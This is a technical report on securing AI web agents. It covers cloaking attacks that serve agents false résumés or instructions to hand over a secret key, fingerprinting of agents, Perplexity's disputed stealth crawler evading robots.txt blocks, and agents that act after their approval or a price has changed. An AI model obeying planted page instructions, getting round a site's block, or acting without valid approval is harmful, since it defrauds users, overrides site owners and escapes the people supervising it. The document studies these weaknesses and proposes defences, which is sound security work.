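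SPLX also tested whether a site could influence a hiring decision. It wrote a job advertisement, a set of criteria and five résumés, and put each résumé on its own page. Four of the pages were the same for every visitor. For the fifth candidate, the server sent AI tools a version with grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas scored all five candidates from their web pages. The same model then scored the résumés that people would see, using downloaded files.

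| Candidate | Score from the pages sent to AI tools | Score from the pages people see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 78 |
| 2 | 38 | 38 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 34 | 34 |
| 5 (altered résumé) | 88 | 26 |

The fifth candidate ranked first with the altered résumé and last with the ordinary one. The other four candidates' scores did not change, which suggests that switching from web pages to files did not itself affect the scores. But SPLX published only one score per candidate for each version and did not report how many times it ran the test, so it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance.

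An exaggerated résumé might score just as well if the applicant showed it to everyone, but cloaking makes the exaggeration harder to discover because a recruiter who opens the link sees the modest version. The altered résumé contained false claims but no instructions to the model, so a filter for prompt injection would have had nothing to flag.

The second demonstration did involve an instruction. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, describes an internal website at the software company JFrog that showed people ordinary programming documentation. AI agents instead got a page that required a secret key from the user's computer to see it. Zychlinski tried this with Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn, and reports that the attack succeeded with all three.

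Zychlinski does not say how many cases there were. If each model made one attempt, three successes would be weak evidence of a high success rate, since an attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about once in 20:

0.37³ ≈ 0.05

The experiment also had no control, such as a site that sent the same demand to everyone, so it can't show whether cloaking made the models more likely to comply. There is no obvious reason why it would, because an agent sees only its own version of the page. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* points out that the agent can't know that other visitors received something else. Cloaking hides the attack from people and from any scanner that examines only the page people receive.

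Newer models may well refuse such a demand, as four of the five did throughout Nakibly and Babo's replay of real attacks. But that resistance helps little against SPLX's altered résumé, where the model did what its user asked and reached a wrong answer because the page was false.

An agent that consults several websites has some protection. *Security of Deep Research Agents* cites Li and colleagues (2026), who argue that modern search agents follow up and cross-check what they read, so a single planted page often has little influence. However, it also cites Dong and colleagues (2026), who added one unreliable website to real search results in 300 test cases. In the worst result, the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time. Neither result is described as involving cloaking. Cross-checking also requires a second source, which an agent may not have for a stranger's résumé. If the agent cites a cloaked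 page in a report, a person who follows the citation will see a clean version.

*AI Agent Traps* (March 2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies attacks on web agents by target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, its dealings with other agents, or the person supervising it. The paper calls showing agents different content "dynamic cloaking" and places it among the attacks on perception, alongside text hidden in a page's code and instructions hidden in images. Its description covers servers that send agents different content and scripts that change the page as it loads, so it includes some reading gaps as well as fetcher gaps. The paper says there is evidence that malicious websites can do this, but the evidence it cites is Zychlinski's paper.

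### How reliably sites can recognise agents

Some agents are easy to recognise because they identify themselves to the server. SPLX's designer site relied on this alone. Two studies from 2026 tested how well a site can identify agents from the way they connect and behave during a visit.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven agents visit a test website 1,000 times each to book a flight, shop or use a forum. They recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. Using 80% of the visits, they trained a classifier to identify which agent was visiting, or whether the visitor was a person, and tested it on the rest. They measured its performance with the F1 score:

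F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For a given agent, P (precision) is the share of visits attributed to it that it actually made, and R (recall) is the share of its visits that the classifier recognised. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, the F1 score would be 0.72. The best classifier's F1 score, averaged over all the agents and people, was 1.00, which means it made no mistakes on the test visits. When the researchers left one of the three tasks out of the training data and tested the classifier on that task, it scored between 0.93 and 0.97.

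Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, used a smaller sample of six agents with 30 visits each, and 30 people. Their classifier identified all 210 visits correctly. If the visits were independent, a result with no errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about

3 / 210 ≈ 1.4%

at the usual 95% confidence level. A classifier can also do well by recognising the researchers' computers instead of the agents. To test for this, Kang and colleagues removed the measurements most likely to reveal the machine or network, and the accuracy stayed at 100%.

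These results are for complete visits, but a server has to choose its first response with much less information about the visitor. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score of just over 0.60. Both studies also tested only agents that their classifiers had been trained on, and only on the researchers' own websites. Wang and colleagues did not design their classifier to identify unfamiliar agents, and Kang and colleagues expect theirs to become less accurate as agents change.

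An ordinary site owner may do much worse than either research team. Wang and colleagues turned on the free AI-blocking tools from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, and sent the same seven agents to their test site. Six completed the tasks. The tools fully blocked only Manus, which Cloudflare lists in its directory of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues think the block probably worked because Manus identifies itself.

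### Legitimate reasons to send agents a different page

Many site owners treat AI visitors differently without meaning harm. Some want to make their pages easier for a model to read. King (2026) reports in *Quick Tip* that one of Cloudflare's blog posts took up 16,180 tokens as an ordinary web page and 3,150 in Markdown, a simple text format, a reduction of about 80%. Cloudflare now offers this conversion as a feature. A shorter page arrives faster and costs less to process.

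Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, found that the magazine TIME sends AI crawlers a stripped-down Markdown copy containing advertisements that human readers never see. A person checking the article in a browser would therefore miss text that a model reading the copy receives.

Other owners want to withhold their work. King, who works in search marketing, recommends hiding original research from AI crawlers so that competitors can't use a chatbot to extract and rewrite it. People and search engines would still receive the full page. King advises against hiding material that the owner wants chatbots to cite. King also concedes that a determined competitor could get around this by posing as an ordinary browser.

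Some of this reluctance is economic. In mid-2025, Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000, according to Cloudflare data cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) notes that sites sometimes mistake agents for scrapers, so these measures may also affect an agent working for a single user.

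Some sites try to protect their owners' work by sending bots false information instead of blocking them. Kang and colleagues list misleading content among the countermeasures that sites already use against bots, and Wang and colleagues cite research that evaluates cloaking as a defence against AI agents. If a site misidentifies a reader's assistant as a scraper, the reader gets the false information.

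People in the industry disagree about whether separate pages for AI are acceptable. King openly calls the practice cloaking and notes that Google forbids it for its search crawler, while ChatGPT has no such guidelines. Green (2026) warns in *Why We Should Fear The Shadow Web We’re Building For AI* that site owners may be forgetting what they learned from search engines and recreating the same kind of problem. By the standard Invernizzi and colleagues applied to search results, a shorter copy of the same article would be harmless because nobody is deceived. Advertisements that only a model reads are harder to classify.

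A moderator that compares the two copies would find differences in all of these cases. It can learn more from what kind of difference it finds. Let H be the set of statements in the copy that people receive and A the set in the agent's copy:

- H − A contains what the site withheld from the agent.
- A − H contains what only the agent was told.

King's method removes original data, so the missing material appears in H − A (what only people see), and A − H (what only agents see) should be empty. The agent's answer may be incomplete, but people can read everything the agent was given. The inflated job titles in SPLX's test appear in A − H, as would a planted instruction, so a moderator should look there first. TIME's advertisements would appear there too, so to judge intent the moderator has to read the additions and consider what they would lead an agent to do. Google noted that even harmless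 guidance on how to summarise a page could easily become malicious if it added misinformation or sent users to another site.

### Whether fetchers should identify themselves

Site owners can only set terms for AI visitors they can recognise. Many use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of a site that automated visitors should leave alone, but nothing forces visitors to obey it. In August 2025, a public dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity, which runs an AI search assistant, showed how differently companies interpret this convention.

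Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still describe their pages after they had blocked its crawlers. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes Cloudflare's investigation. Cloudflare set up websites on newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed, prohibited all automated access, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered with details of their content. Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared fetcher, a second fetcher posing as an ordinary browser tried instead. It attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to the second fetcher and 20 to 25 million to the declared one, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped when the site's rules prohibited access.

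Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) rejects both Cloudflare's findings and the principle behind them. Perplexity says Cloudflare mistook traffic from BrowserBase, an unrelated cloud browser company, for Perplexity's. It says it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to it. It also argues that an assistant that opens a page to answer a person's question is acting for that person and is not a crawler, and that it does not store the page or train on it. Perplexity adds that Google also gives requests made on a user's behalf priority over robots.txt.

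Cloudflare did not publish enough of its method for outsiders to verify the traffic figures. But its test on new domains does not depend on those figures, and Perplexity did not explain in its reply how the assistant learned what was on the sites. Fast Company Middle East observed that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt and instead defended doing so. Both companies had commercial interests in the dispute, since Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots and Perplexity needs access to pages to answer questions.

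The main disagreement is about whose wishes should govern how a fetcher behaves. Corral and colleagues hold that an honest operator declares its identity, uses a separate bot for each activity and never evades a block. Without these norms, site owners can't refuse AI visitors, charge them or send them a lighter page. Perplexity argues that a page open to a person should also be open to the software that person uses, and that a company like Cloudflare should not decide which assistants may read the web.

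Agents also have a security reason to conceal themselves. If a malicious site can't tell agents from people, it can't target agents without risking showing people the attack. Zychlinski therefore recommends that agents blend in with human traffic. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing something similar. Phishing scanners already disguise themselves for security reasons. To find pages that show agents different content, Zychlinski suggests that security services build crawlers like PhishParrot, which imitates different kinds of visitor. Franklin and colleagues warn that if rules required agents to identify themselves, attackers could use that information to send them tailored attacks.

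Concealment has limits, however. The two fingerprinting studies suggest that a well-equipped site could still recognise many agents that don't identify themselves. A site may also refuse to serve a concealed agent. Cloudflare says that its systems identified all the undeclared traffic it observed as automated, and that none of it passed the tests meant to let people through. If many agents pose as people, site owners also have more reason to give every visitor such tests.

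Web Bot Auth is a proposal to make honest identification more reliable. An agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, which a site can check against the operator's public key. An agent's name is easy to copy, but an impostor can't produce the signature without the operator's private key, so a site can admit a known agent without also admitting everyone who claims to be that agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests by August 2025. Wang and colleagues found that several others, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet browser, were not using Web Bot Auth. Operators that do use it can choose which requests to sign.

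A signature identifies the visitor to the site, but the site can still send that visitor a different page from the one everyone else gets. In the notation above, the signature gives the server reliable information about f but does not constrain c(u, t, f). A dishonest site could use it to recognise its target with certainty. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reported in November that sites can now use a scrambled user ID to act against a single account behind a shared agent. This lets a site stop one abusive user without blocking everyone who uses the same agent, but it also lets the site vary its responses by account. According to Rijo, a new coalition is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

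Franklin and colleagues suggest that websites could make declarations too, through a standard for marking content intended for AI. A publisher like TIME could then state that it has a separate version for models, and a moderator could treat undeclared differences with more suspicion. A malicious site could make the same declaration, so the moderator would still have to read the version the agent receives.

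## Agents that act on a page or record after it has changed

An AI agent can create a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw without a separate moderator. It reads a page or record, spends several seconds deciding what to do, and then clicks or writes as if the content had not changed. Reading is the check, and clicking or writing is the use. The same program does both, so there is no gap between separate fetchers, but the content can still change before the agent acts.

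An agent can act on an outdated view even when nobody is attacking it. Yi Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap: Action Rebinding Attacks against Android GUI Agents*, give the example of an agent that decides to tap a phone's "send" button, but a call comes in first and the tap answers it. Other agents can also cause the change. *CoAgent* (2026), which deals with several agents working on shared data, uses the term "stale-view gap" for the difference between what an agent has read and what is now true.

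### Tool calls that rely on an earlier reading

Lilienthal and Hong studied agents that work through tools such as an inbox, a calendar or a bank account. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates banking, travel booking, an office workspace and Slack messaging. They removed tasks about prompt injection and tasks that needed only one tool call, which left 66. For each remaining task, they judged by hand whether a later call in AgentDojo's reference solution relied on something that could have changed since an earlier call read it. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks as open to this flaw.

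The researchers tried three remedies on their GPT-4o agent. The simplest was to have a model rewrite the user's request. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The researchers attribute the small drop to most requests being so explicit that new wording left the agent little choice of tools. Rewriting also can't help much if the agent has no tool that checks and acts in one step.

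The next remedy used GPT-4o to read the descriptions of all the tools and label the pairs that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then followed the agent's calls and intervened before the agent completed such a pair. It caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those the agent produced itself. GPT-4o labelled the pairs without using the user's request, which the researchers had considered when labelling by hand.

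The monitor seems to have raised few false alarms. Lilienthal and Hong report a score called the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. For a detector that only answers yes or no,

area = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

A detection rate of 14% with no false alarms gives a score of (0.14 + 1 − 0) / 2 = 0.57, exactly what the paper reports for the agent's own sequences. However, only about ten of the tasks were safe, and no false alarms in ten tasks is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

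The last remedy, tool fusing, replaces two calls with one tool that does both without returning to the model in between. It cut the average attack window by 95%, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

The published logs show that this figure is too favourable. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and to reply there. The agent lists the channels, reads the messages in four of them and writes its reply. The monitor substitutes a fused tool only after that, and the tool lists the channels again and sends the reply. If Alice had deleted the question in the meantime, the agent would still have answered it. The 0.08 seconds is the time between the second listing and the reply, but the model based its decision on the messages it had read earlier. To close the gap, the fused tool would have to check that the reason for the reply still held.

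With all three remedies in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to about five in a set of 66 tasks. It is unclear why the starting figure was so low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. The vulnerable runs may have been counted with the monitor, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, most of them went uncounted both before and after the remedies were applied.

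This is weak evidence that the remedies work. A difference of three tasks could easily be chance, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, is several generations old. The study also counted sequences in which a change could have done harm, not runs in which a record changed.

### Pages that change while the agent is thinking

Jiang and colleagues tested what ten open-source browser agents do when a page changes. The tests covered three kinds of change, on nine pages the researchers had built and five real websites.

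| Kind of change | Built pages | Real pages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3 | 2 | A subscription prompt appears where a link was |
| Data | 4 | 3 | A price rises |
| Expiry | 2 | 0 | A one-time login code runs out |

The real pages were rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once.

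Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent reads it (the check) and s_u its state when the agent's action takes effect (the use). For an action a, Bind(a, s) is the element or value that a refers to when the page is in state s. The flaw occurs when

Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

In one of the built pages, the user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to press the purchase button. While it is deciding, the price rises to $700:

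- Bind(buy, s_c) = a ticket for $500
- Bind(buy, s_u) = a ticket for $700

The button is still in the same place and works normally, so the agent agrees to pay $100 more than the user allowed. The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent has no second chance to notice it.

The two sides would also differ if the price had risen from $500 to $550, even though the purchase would then be within the limit. The condition therefore identifies every action whose meaning has changed, including actions that are still acceptable.

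All ten agents failed some of the tests.

| Agents | Layout cases failed (of 5) | Data cases failed (of 7) | Expiry cases failed (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, WebVoyager, Browser-Use | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Each of the other seven | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The three agents that resisted layout changes select an element by its identity in the page's code. If the element moves, the click follows it, and if it disappears, the action usually fails without clicking anything else. The other agents click at a position on the screen, where something else may have appeared. One of them, Midscene, also reads the page's code, but this did not help because it still clicks by position.

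Much like the file descriptor in the sendmail fix, an element's identity keeps referring to the same thing when its surroundings change. But it refers only to the button, not the price next to it or the time left on a login code, so none of the agents resisted the other two kinds of change.

The researchers set the built pages to change while the agent was deciding, so the results show that the agents did not cope with such changes, but not how often these changes occur in ordinary browsing. Some failures were mild. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if it reported a share price that was a few seconds old, and in the expiry cases the site rejected a late code.

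### Validation just before acting

Jiang and colleagues then built a defence that checks the page again immediately before each action. While the agent is deciding, a monitor in the browser records changes to the page's structure and text, to attributes such as whether a button is disabled, and to the size of visible elements. It is designed to ignore cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. If the monitor has recorded any changes, the program cancels the action and alerts the user; otherwise the action goes ahead.

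They added this to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. They counted a case as triggered if the agent made the mistake in any of the ten runs.

| Defence | Cases triggered |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt about page updates | 100% |
| Validation just before acting | 0% |

The warning had no measurable effect because the agent still chose its action based on an old observation of the page and carried it out seconds later.

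Validation added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds that a model typically needs to decide. It left a window of about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the action. If deciding takes ten seconds, the window shrinks by a factor of

10 / 0.13 ≈ 77

The researchers also tried to make a page change within the remaining window, and succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts with one strategy and 3 of 1,000 with another. These rates are low, but at the same rates a malicious site could succeed 200 to 300 times if 100,000 agents visited it.

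The fall from 100% to 0% is little evidence of how useful the protected agent is. The page changed in all 14 cases, so an agent that never acted would also have scored 0%. Jiang and colleagues counted mistakes but did not report how many tasks the agent completed. On a page like Yahoo Finance, where the price updates every few seconds while the market is open, the check might cancel every attempt.

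They acknowledge that ordinary websites often change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, and that these changes can cause unnecessary pauses and alerts, but they give no false-alarm rate. They suggest that site owners could help by keeping buttons in place and separating them from advertisements.

They also suggest checking after the action. A model would compare the result with what the agent had intended and make a new plan if the two did not match. This requires an extra model call at every step, and the model's judgement can vary from one run to the next. The check also comes too late if the agent has bought something it can't return.

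### The same flaw on phones and desktops

Few researchers have studied this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) surveys 39 papers and assigns only two, the studies above, to its category for time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. Rashidi links the flaw to a broader one, in which a system checks a permission once and then trusts it indefinitely. The survey omits the January study of Android agents and an April study of desktop agents, perhaps because it focuses on agents that write code.

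In the January study, Qian and colleagues tested six Android agents. The average gap between reading the screen and acting ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. A malicious app without any sensitive permissions redirected a single action every time. They also found that safety rules that force an agent to pause before acting can increase the risk by giving an attack more time to succeed.

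*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, April 2026) measured the gap between check and use in ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The attacker in this study already has a program running on the user's computer, which is harder to arrange than a malicious web page.

Xu proposes taking a second screenshot just before each click and comparing it with the one the agent used. The comparison takes less than a tenth of a second. With Claude, it stopped the click in all 180 trials where something visible had changed. In another 45 trials, the web page changed without changing its appearance. The comparison flagged one of these, apparently because of an unrelated animation.

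The page monitor that Jiang and colleagues built tracks the page's code, so it can detect some changes that a screenshot doesn't show. It can't detect a window that belongs to another program. Neither study tested the two defences together.

Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but those screens were almost still, with less than 0.04% of the pixels changing. In the trials with an attacker, only 75 of the 180 visible changes redirected Claude's click when the defence was off. Another 45 were banners in a corner of the screen, away from where Claude was clicking. The defence stopped Claude in all 45 of those trials too, so an ordinary notification would probably also trigger it.

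### Telling harmless changes from harmful ones

An agent could avoid many of these interruptions by checking whether its reason for acting still holds, not just whether anything has changed. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a defective product. Its refund limit is £100, and it waits for approval before paying.

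| Change while the agent waits | Is the refund still justified? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Yes | Continue |
| The limit falls to £50 | No | Block the refund |
| A correction shows that the product was not defective | No | Make a new plan |
| Another worker issues the refund | No | Block the refund |

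Each of the five changes gives a record a new version number, so a check that reacts to any new version would stop all five refunds, even though two are still justified.

Lyu and colleagues compared the approaches on 15 scripted changes, six of them harmless. Starting over after every change prevented all the harmful actions but also interrupted all six harmless cases. The approach that tested the conditions made no mistakes. This result shows little more than that the program works as designed, because no language model took part and the researchers defined the correct outcomes with the same rules that the program applied.

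*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison that used a real database and 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. Before each write, the database applied one of three checks.

| The write goes ahead if | Harmless changes that blocked it | Runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
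| This record has not changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

Without a check, 45.5% of runs ended in an unsafe write, and each of the three checks prevented all of these writes. The middle figure of 80% depends on the researchers' choice of cases, because four fifths of the harmless changes affected the record itself.

In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, which was closer to a busy page, sixteen programs kept changing records while agents decided what to do. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the share of all attempts that the record check needlessly blocked rose from 4.8% to 45.5%. The experiment used database records, not web pages, so the numbers don't transfer directly. But they suggest that a check that reacts to every change becomes much less useful on a site that constantly updates.

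A weakness of testing conditions is that someone has to state them all beforehand. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval, and the check missed all five. The cruder record check stopped three of them, simply because the record had changed. On a shopping site, it is easy to state "the price is at most $600" but harder to list everything else the buyer takes for granted, such as the seller and the return terms.

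The program that runs the agent should also keep track of the version, rather than rely on the model to do so. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number that the model had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini, the worst of the three models, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version. No unsafe writes occurred when the program recorded the number at the time of reading.

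### Browser features that would join the check to the click

Validation in the browser leaves a gap of 0.13 seconds between the check and the click because they are separate commands. Jiang and colleagues propose two features that browser makers could add to close this gap.

One defense would be for the browser to briefly freeze a small part of the page, such as the area around a button, while the agent checks it and clicks. The rest of the page would keep updating.

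The other is a conditional action, in which the agent would send the browser a click together with a condition, such as a digest of the relevant parts of the page, the identity of the button or its position. The browser would perform the click only if the condition still held. Otherwise it would return an error, and the agent would read the page again. This resembles the If-Match header in HTTP, but here the user's browser does the comparing, so the site's operator can't simply ignore the condition.

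A digest would still block the ticket purchase if the price rose to $550. Allowing the purchase would require a condition that expresses the user's limit. A freeze lets the agent apply any test that finishes quickly, but if a language model takes several seconds to run the test, that part of the page stays frozen the whole time.

Both features control only what happens in the browser. If an airline raises the price on its server without updating the page, the browser will still find $500 and allow the click. Zheng and colleagues measured a similar gap in a system that requested permission from a separate service before each write. In 9.1% of runs, the write went ahead even though the service had withdrawn permission just after granting it. To close the gap for the ticket, the airline would have to accept an order with a maximum price and check the current price against it while processing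 the sale. The buyer would still have to trust the airline to make that check.

### How newer models respond to a change

More recent models do not solve the problem by themselves. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models 18 tasks that required a lasting change, such as updating a support ticket. The prompt allowed this change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. After the model had started, the approval or one of those facts changed. Depending on the test condition, the model received no signal, had a tool for looking up the current status, or received a notice of what had changed.

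| Model | Acted without valid approval: no signal | With a status tool | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface refused some of the tasks as possible cybersecurity misuse.

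Without a signal, the agents could not have discovered most of the changes, but in 14 of the 36 runs, rereading the records would have revealed the change. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those 14 runs and Sonnet in 9. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol the most. That model looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in only 12 and improved much less.

The notices worked much better than the general warning that Jiang and colleagues put in their agent's prompt, probably because a notice states what has changed. Zheng and colleagues found something similar when they told small models why the database had blocked an action. The models tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. This fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and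 gave its current value.

A notice helps only if it arrives before the agent acts. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, so the notice came too late.

Ordinary agent tests can miss these mistakes. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test, and withdrew the approval just before the agent changed the customer's account. Four of the models still made the change in all 12 of their runs and received full marks, because the test checks only the final state of the database.

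The flaw has also affected products that people use. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws that vendors have fixed in the agents Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. In one, OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even if somebody had since rewritten it. The other 12 involved no change over time, because the approval had never covered what the agent did.

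In another experiment, agents had to fix bugs in a software project and publish the result, but they lost permission to publish before they finished. When the publishing service checked only that the code had not changed, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs. When the service checked permission in the same step as publication, it refused in all 12 runs. In 11 of those, the agent then published to a test environment, which its instructions named as the alternative and which it had separate permission to use.

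## Designs in which the checker and the model read the same copy

The application downloads the page once and gives the stored copy to both the moderator and the model, so the content stays the same between the check and the use. This works for an agent that only needs to read the page, but an agent that buys a plane ticket has to use the airline's live page. If the application has to download the page again, it can test whether the bytes are the same.

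### A fetch-once pipeline

With one fetch and one extraction, the earlier notation becomes much shorter:

b = c(u, t, f)

x = r(b)

The moderator judges the text x, and if x passes, the model reads x. Both receive text that was fetched at the same time, by the same fetcher, and extracted by the same method, so none of the three gaps can occur.

A program can do this in seven steps:

1. Check the web address before contacting anyone, and reject unsupported types and private network addresses.
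2. Look up the host name once, and check every network address that DNS returns.
3. Connect to a network address that passed, without another lookup.
4. If the server redirects the request, treat the destination as a new web address and go back to step 1.
5. Store the bytes with their digest.
6. Extract the text once.
7. Give that text to the moderator and, if it passes, to the model.

The first four steps protect the developer's own network, because the program may be requesting an address that a stranger chose. PyPI's *ssrfguard* describes an open-source Python package that carries them out. The package's function for opening a connection receives only the numeric addresses that passed the check, not the host name, so it can't look the name up again.

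The package includes a demonstration in which a DNS server returns a permitted address once and then returns the address of a cloud metadata service. The first request reaches the permitted machine, and so does the second, because it reuses the open connection. The third needs a new connection, so the package looks up the name again, gets the forbidden address and blocks the request.

Pinning must not weaken the encryption. A secure connection normally checks that the site's certificate matches the host name, and a program that supplied only the numeric address would lose that protection, so the package still checks the certificate against the name. It also does not allow proxies, which are servers that forward requests, because a proxy would do its own lookup. A company that sends all its traffic through a proxy has to check and pin addresses at the proxy.

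Checking an ordinary web address takes about 4.2 microseconds of processor time. The HTTP client itself uses about 170 microseconds per request, so the check adds about

4.2 / 170 ≈ 2.5%

The double lookup that LangChain fixed in April is a common mistake. According to PyPI, seven projects had it in 2026, including the agent frameworks crewAI and pydantic-ai. The package's developer also claims that every other Python guard of this kind has the flaw, which is too strong because LangChain's fix also pins the connection. The package has 1,160 tests of its own but no independent audit.

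Some major products do not pin the connection. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, looks up a host name and blocks private addresses before allowing a connection. OpenAI acknowledges that this reduces the risk of DNS rebinding but that eliminating it would require pinning. It advises customers who expect hostile DNS to also block such connections at a lower level of the network.

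Steps 5 to 7 protect the content. The application should store each copy under its digest instead of its web address, because a later download from the same address could otherwise overwrite the checked copy. Bishop and Dilger's distinction between path names and file descriptors applies here too.

The moderator and the model get the same text whether the extractor keeps hidden text or removes it. But the moderator has to read all of that text. If it can handle only the first 5,000 words of a 20,000-word page, the application should either check the page in parts or cut the model's copy to the same 5,000 words.

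The model must also have no other way to open the page. Many models have their own web tools, and a model that uses one to follow the original link will read an unchecked copy.

| Step | Gap it closes | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the name once and pin the connection | None, but it protects the network | A second lookup leads to a private machine |
| Recheck each redirect | None, but it protects the network | A permitted site forwards the program to a forbidden machine |
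| Store the bytes | Time and fetcher gaps | The model fetches a different page |
| Keep a digest | None, but it reveals changes to the stored copy | Somebody replaces the stored copy unnoticed |
| Extract the text once | Reading gap | The model reads a hidden comment that the moderator's extractor dropped |
| Give the model only the checked text | Keeps all three closed | The model opens the address itself |

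### Passing bytes or a stored file

A developer may prefer to send the downloaded file to both services and let each extract the text. As with images, this closes the time and fetcher gaps, but the reading gap stays open because each service has its own extractor. With a PDF, one service may read the text stored in the file while the other reads pictures of the pages.

Some model providers fetch pages themselves while the model is answering, so the application sees the content only afterwards. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes one such tool, in which Claude requests a page, Anthropic's servers retrieve it, and the application receives the page's text and retrieval time along with Claude's answer.

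The application can moderate the same text that Claude read, but only after Claude has read it. It can still withhold a bad answer from the user, but by then Claude may have used another tool because of an instruction on the page. Later turns are easier to protect because the conversation now contains the text, so Claude can reread it without another fetch.

In a newer version of the tool, Claude can write code to filter a page before reading it. A moderator that judges the full page therefore reads more text than Claude does. Filtering can change the text's meaning, for example by keeping a drug's dosage but dropping the warning after it, so the moderator should ideally judge the filtered version.

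### Shared caches and search indexes

Companies that run web search tools already store copies of many pages. If a moderator and a model both read the same stored copy, the website can't send them different content, because neither of them contacts it. Cloaking also becomes much less useful, because a site that sends the company's crawler a harmless page has given the model that same page.

According to OpenAI's *Web search* guide for developers, the search tool has live access by default, but one setting restricts it to stored results. An older preview version of the tool ignores that setting and stays live, so a developer who hasn't migrated may wrongly believe the restriction is on. Another OpenAI guide, also called *Web search*, lists live, cached and disabled modes for agents, with live as the default.

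Codex uses cached search results unless the user turns on live search or gives the agent full access to the computer. OpenAI allows only cached search when its own staff use Codex (OpenAI, 2026).

AWS's *Web Search* describes a tool for OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock that gets all its content from pages Amazon has stored. Google's *URL context* describes one that looks for a stored copy first and contacts the website only if there is none.

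| Tool | Source of pages by default | If there is no stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's search tool for developers | Live web | May fetch the page live, unless the developer allows only stored results |
| OpenAI Codex | Stored pages | Does not fetch the page live |
| ChatGPT with offline web search | Stored pages | Can't retrieve the page |
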